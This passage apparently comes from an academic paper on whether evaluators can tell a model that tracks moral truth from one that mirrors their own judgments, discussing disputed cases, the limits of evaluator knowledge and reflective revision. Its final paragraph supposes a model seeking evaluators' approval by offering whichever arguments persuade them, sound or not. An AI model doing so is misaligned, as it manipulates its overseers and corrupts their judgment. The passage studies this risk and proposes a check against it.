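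These limits apply to an observer who only watches. A developer with a copy of the model can run it on stories about strangers without inferring anything about its internal model of the world. Watching an agent in several environments also narrows down what it might believe. The assumption that the agent has an internal model is plausible for capable systems. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to handle a wide enough range of tasks must have a model of its environment encoded in its behaviour. The proof covers only fully observed environments and does not show how the agent uses the model. The limits therefore matter most when developers cannot stage a situation convincingly, which is usually not a problem when they only need the model's verdict on a described case.

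### What the disputed cases can show

In the five-feature world, a developer can test the model on all four disputed cases. If the model matches the labels everywhere else, four "wrong" verdicts mean that it computes M, and four "not wrong" verdicts mean that it computes H. The other 14 possible patterns of verdicts match neither function.

The evaluators can do part of this test without knowing M, because they can compare the model's verdicts with their own. If the model stably disagrees with them about any case, it does not compute H, whoever is right. But 15 of the 16 possible patterns disagree with H somewhere, and only one of them belongs to M. Disagreement can therefore refute the mirror hypothesis without showing that the model is a tracker. To establish that, the evaluators would need to know that harming strangers is wrong, which leads to a difficulty:

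1. A case can separate M from H only if they give different verdicts on it.
2. To read the model's answer as tracking, someone has to know M's verdict on that case.
3. If the evaluators knew M's verdict and answered sincerely, they would give it, so M and H would not differ on that case.
4. Therefore, the evaluators cannot use such a case to show that the model is a tracker.

The conclusion applies only to what these evaluators know when they give their verdicts. Other people can recognise the blind spot, including a developer who doesn't share it. A developer can also create the situation deliberately by taking labels from people who make a known moral mistake, training a model only on cases where the mistake doesn't affect their labels, and then testing it on cases where it would. This would show whether the training process reproduces that mistake. Using the result to predict what happens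 with mistakes nobody has noticed would be a further induction, which again raises Goodman's question about which pattern to project.

The evaluators may also be only partly uncertain about M. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that harming strangers is wrong, and the model returns "wrong" in all four disputed cases. They can then be at most 80% confident that the model is a tracker, because if harming strangers is not wrong, it has misjudged all four cases.

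### Reasons endorsed on reflection

Disagreeing with the model might lead the evaluators to reconsider. Suppose the model, or a stranger, points out that the victim suffered as much as a friend would have and did not consent. The evaluators already accept that suffering and lack of consent made the familiar cases wrong. They try to explain why familiarity should change the verdict, cannot find a reason, and give up their view about strangers.

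This argument does not obviously beg the question, because it does not assume that harming strangers is wrong. The evaluators consistently apply reasons they already accepted. The argument also fits a principle Jackman favours, that what a speaker's words mean depends on which of the speaker's beliefs would survive an idealised process of revision. If the belief that strangers may be harmed would not survive, then the evaluators' word "wrong" already covered harm to strangers, and their verdicts were mistaken by their own standard.

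Evaluators who value loyalty might consider the same argument and decide instead that familiarity matters. If reflection were the test of moral truth, their verdicts on strangers would be correct. Whether they reject familiarity as morally relevant depends on their other beliefs, such as what they think strangers are like.

Reflection can also remove a belief without replacing it. Clarke-Doane and Baras describe Sara, who has always believed that incest is wrong even when it has no bad consequences. When she thinks about it, she finds no reason for either view and becomes agnostic. If evaluators became agnostic about a disputed case in this way, they would have no verdict to compare with the model's.

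The greatest difficulty arises when the model supplies the reasons. The evaluators still reach their own verdict after hearing its arguments, but under new conditions. A model that aims at their approval could learn which arguments persuade them and offer those, whether or not they are sound. The evaluators can check for this by having the model argue both sides of questions whose answers are already settled. If they accept 80% of the sound arguments and 60% of the unsound ones, their acceptance is weak evidence that an argument is sound, raising the probability from 50% to about 57%.
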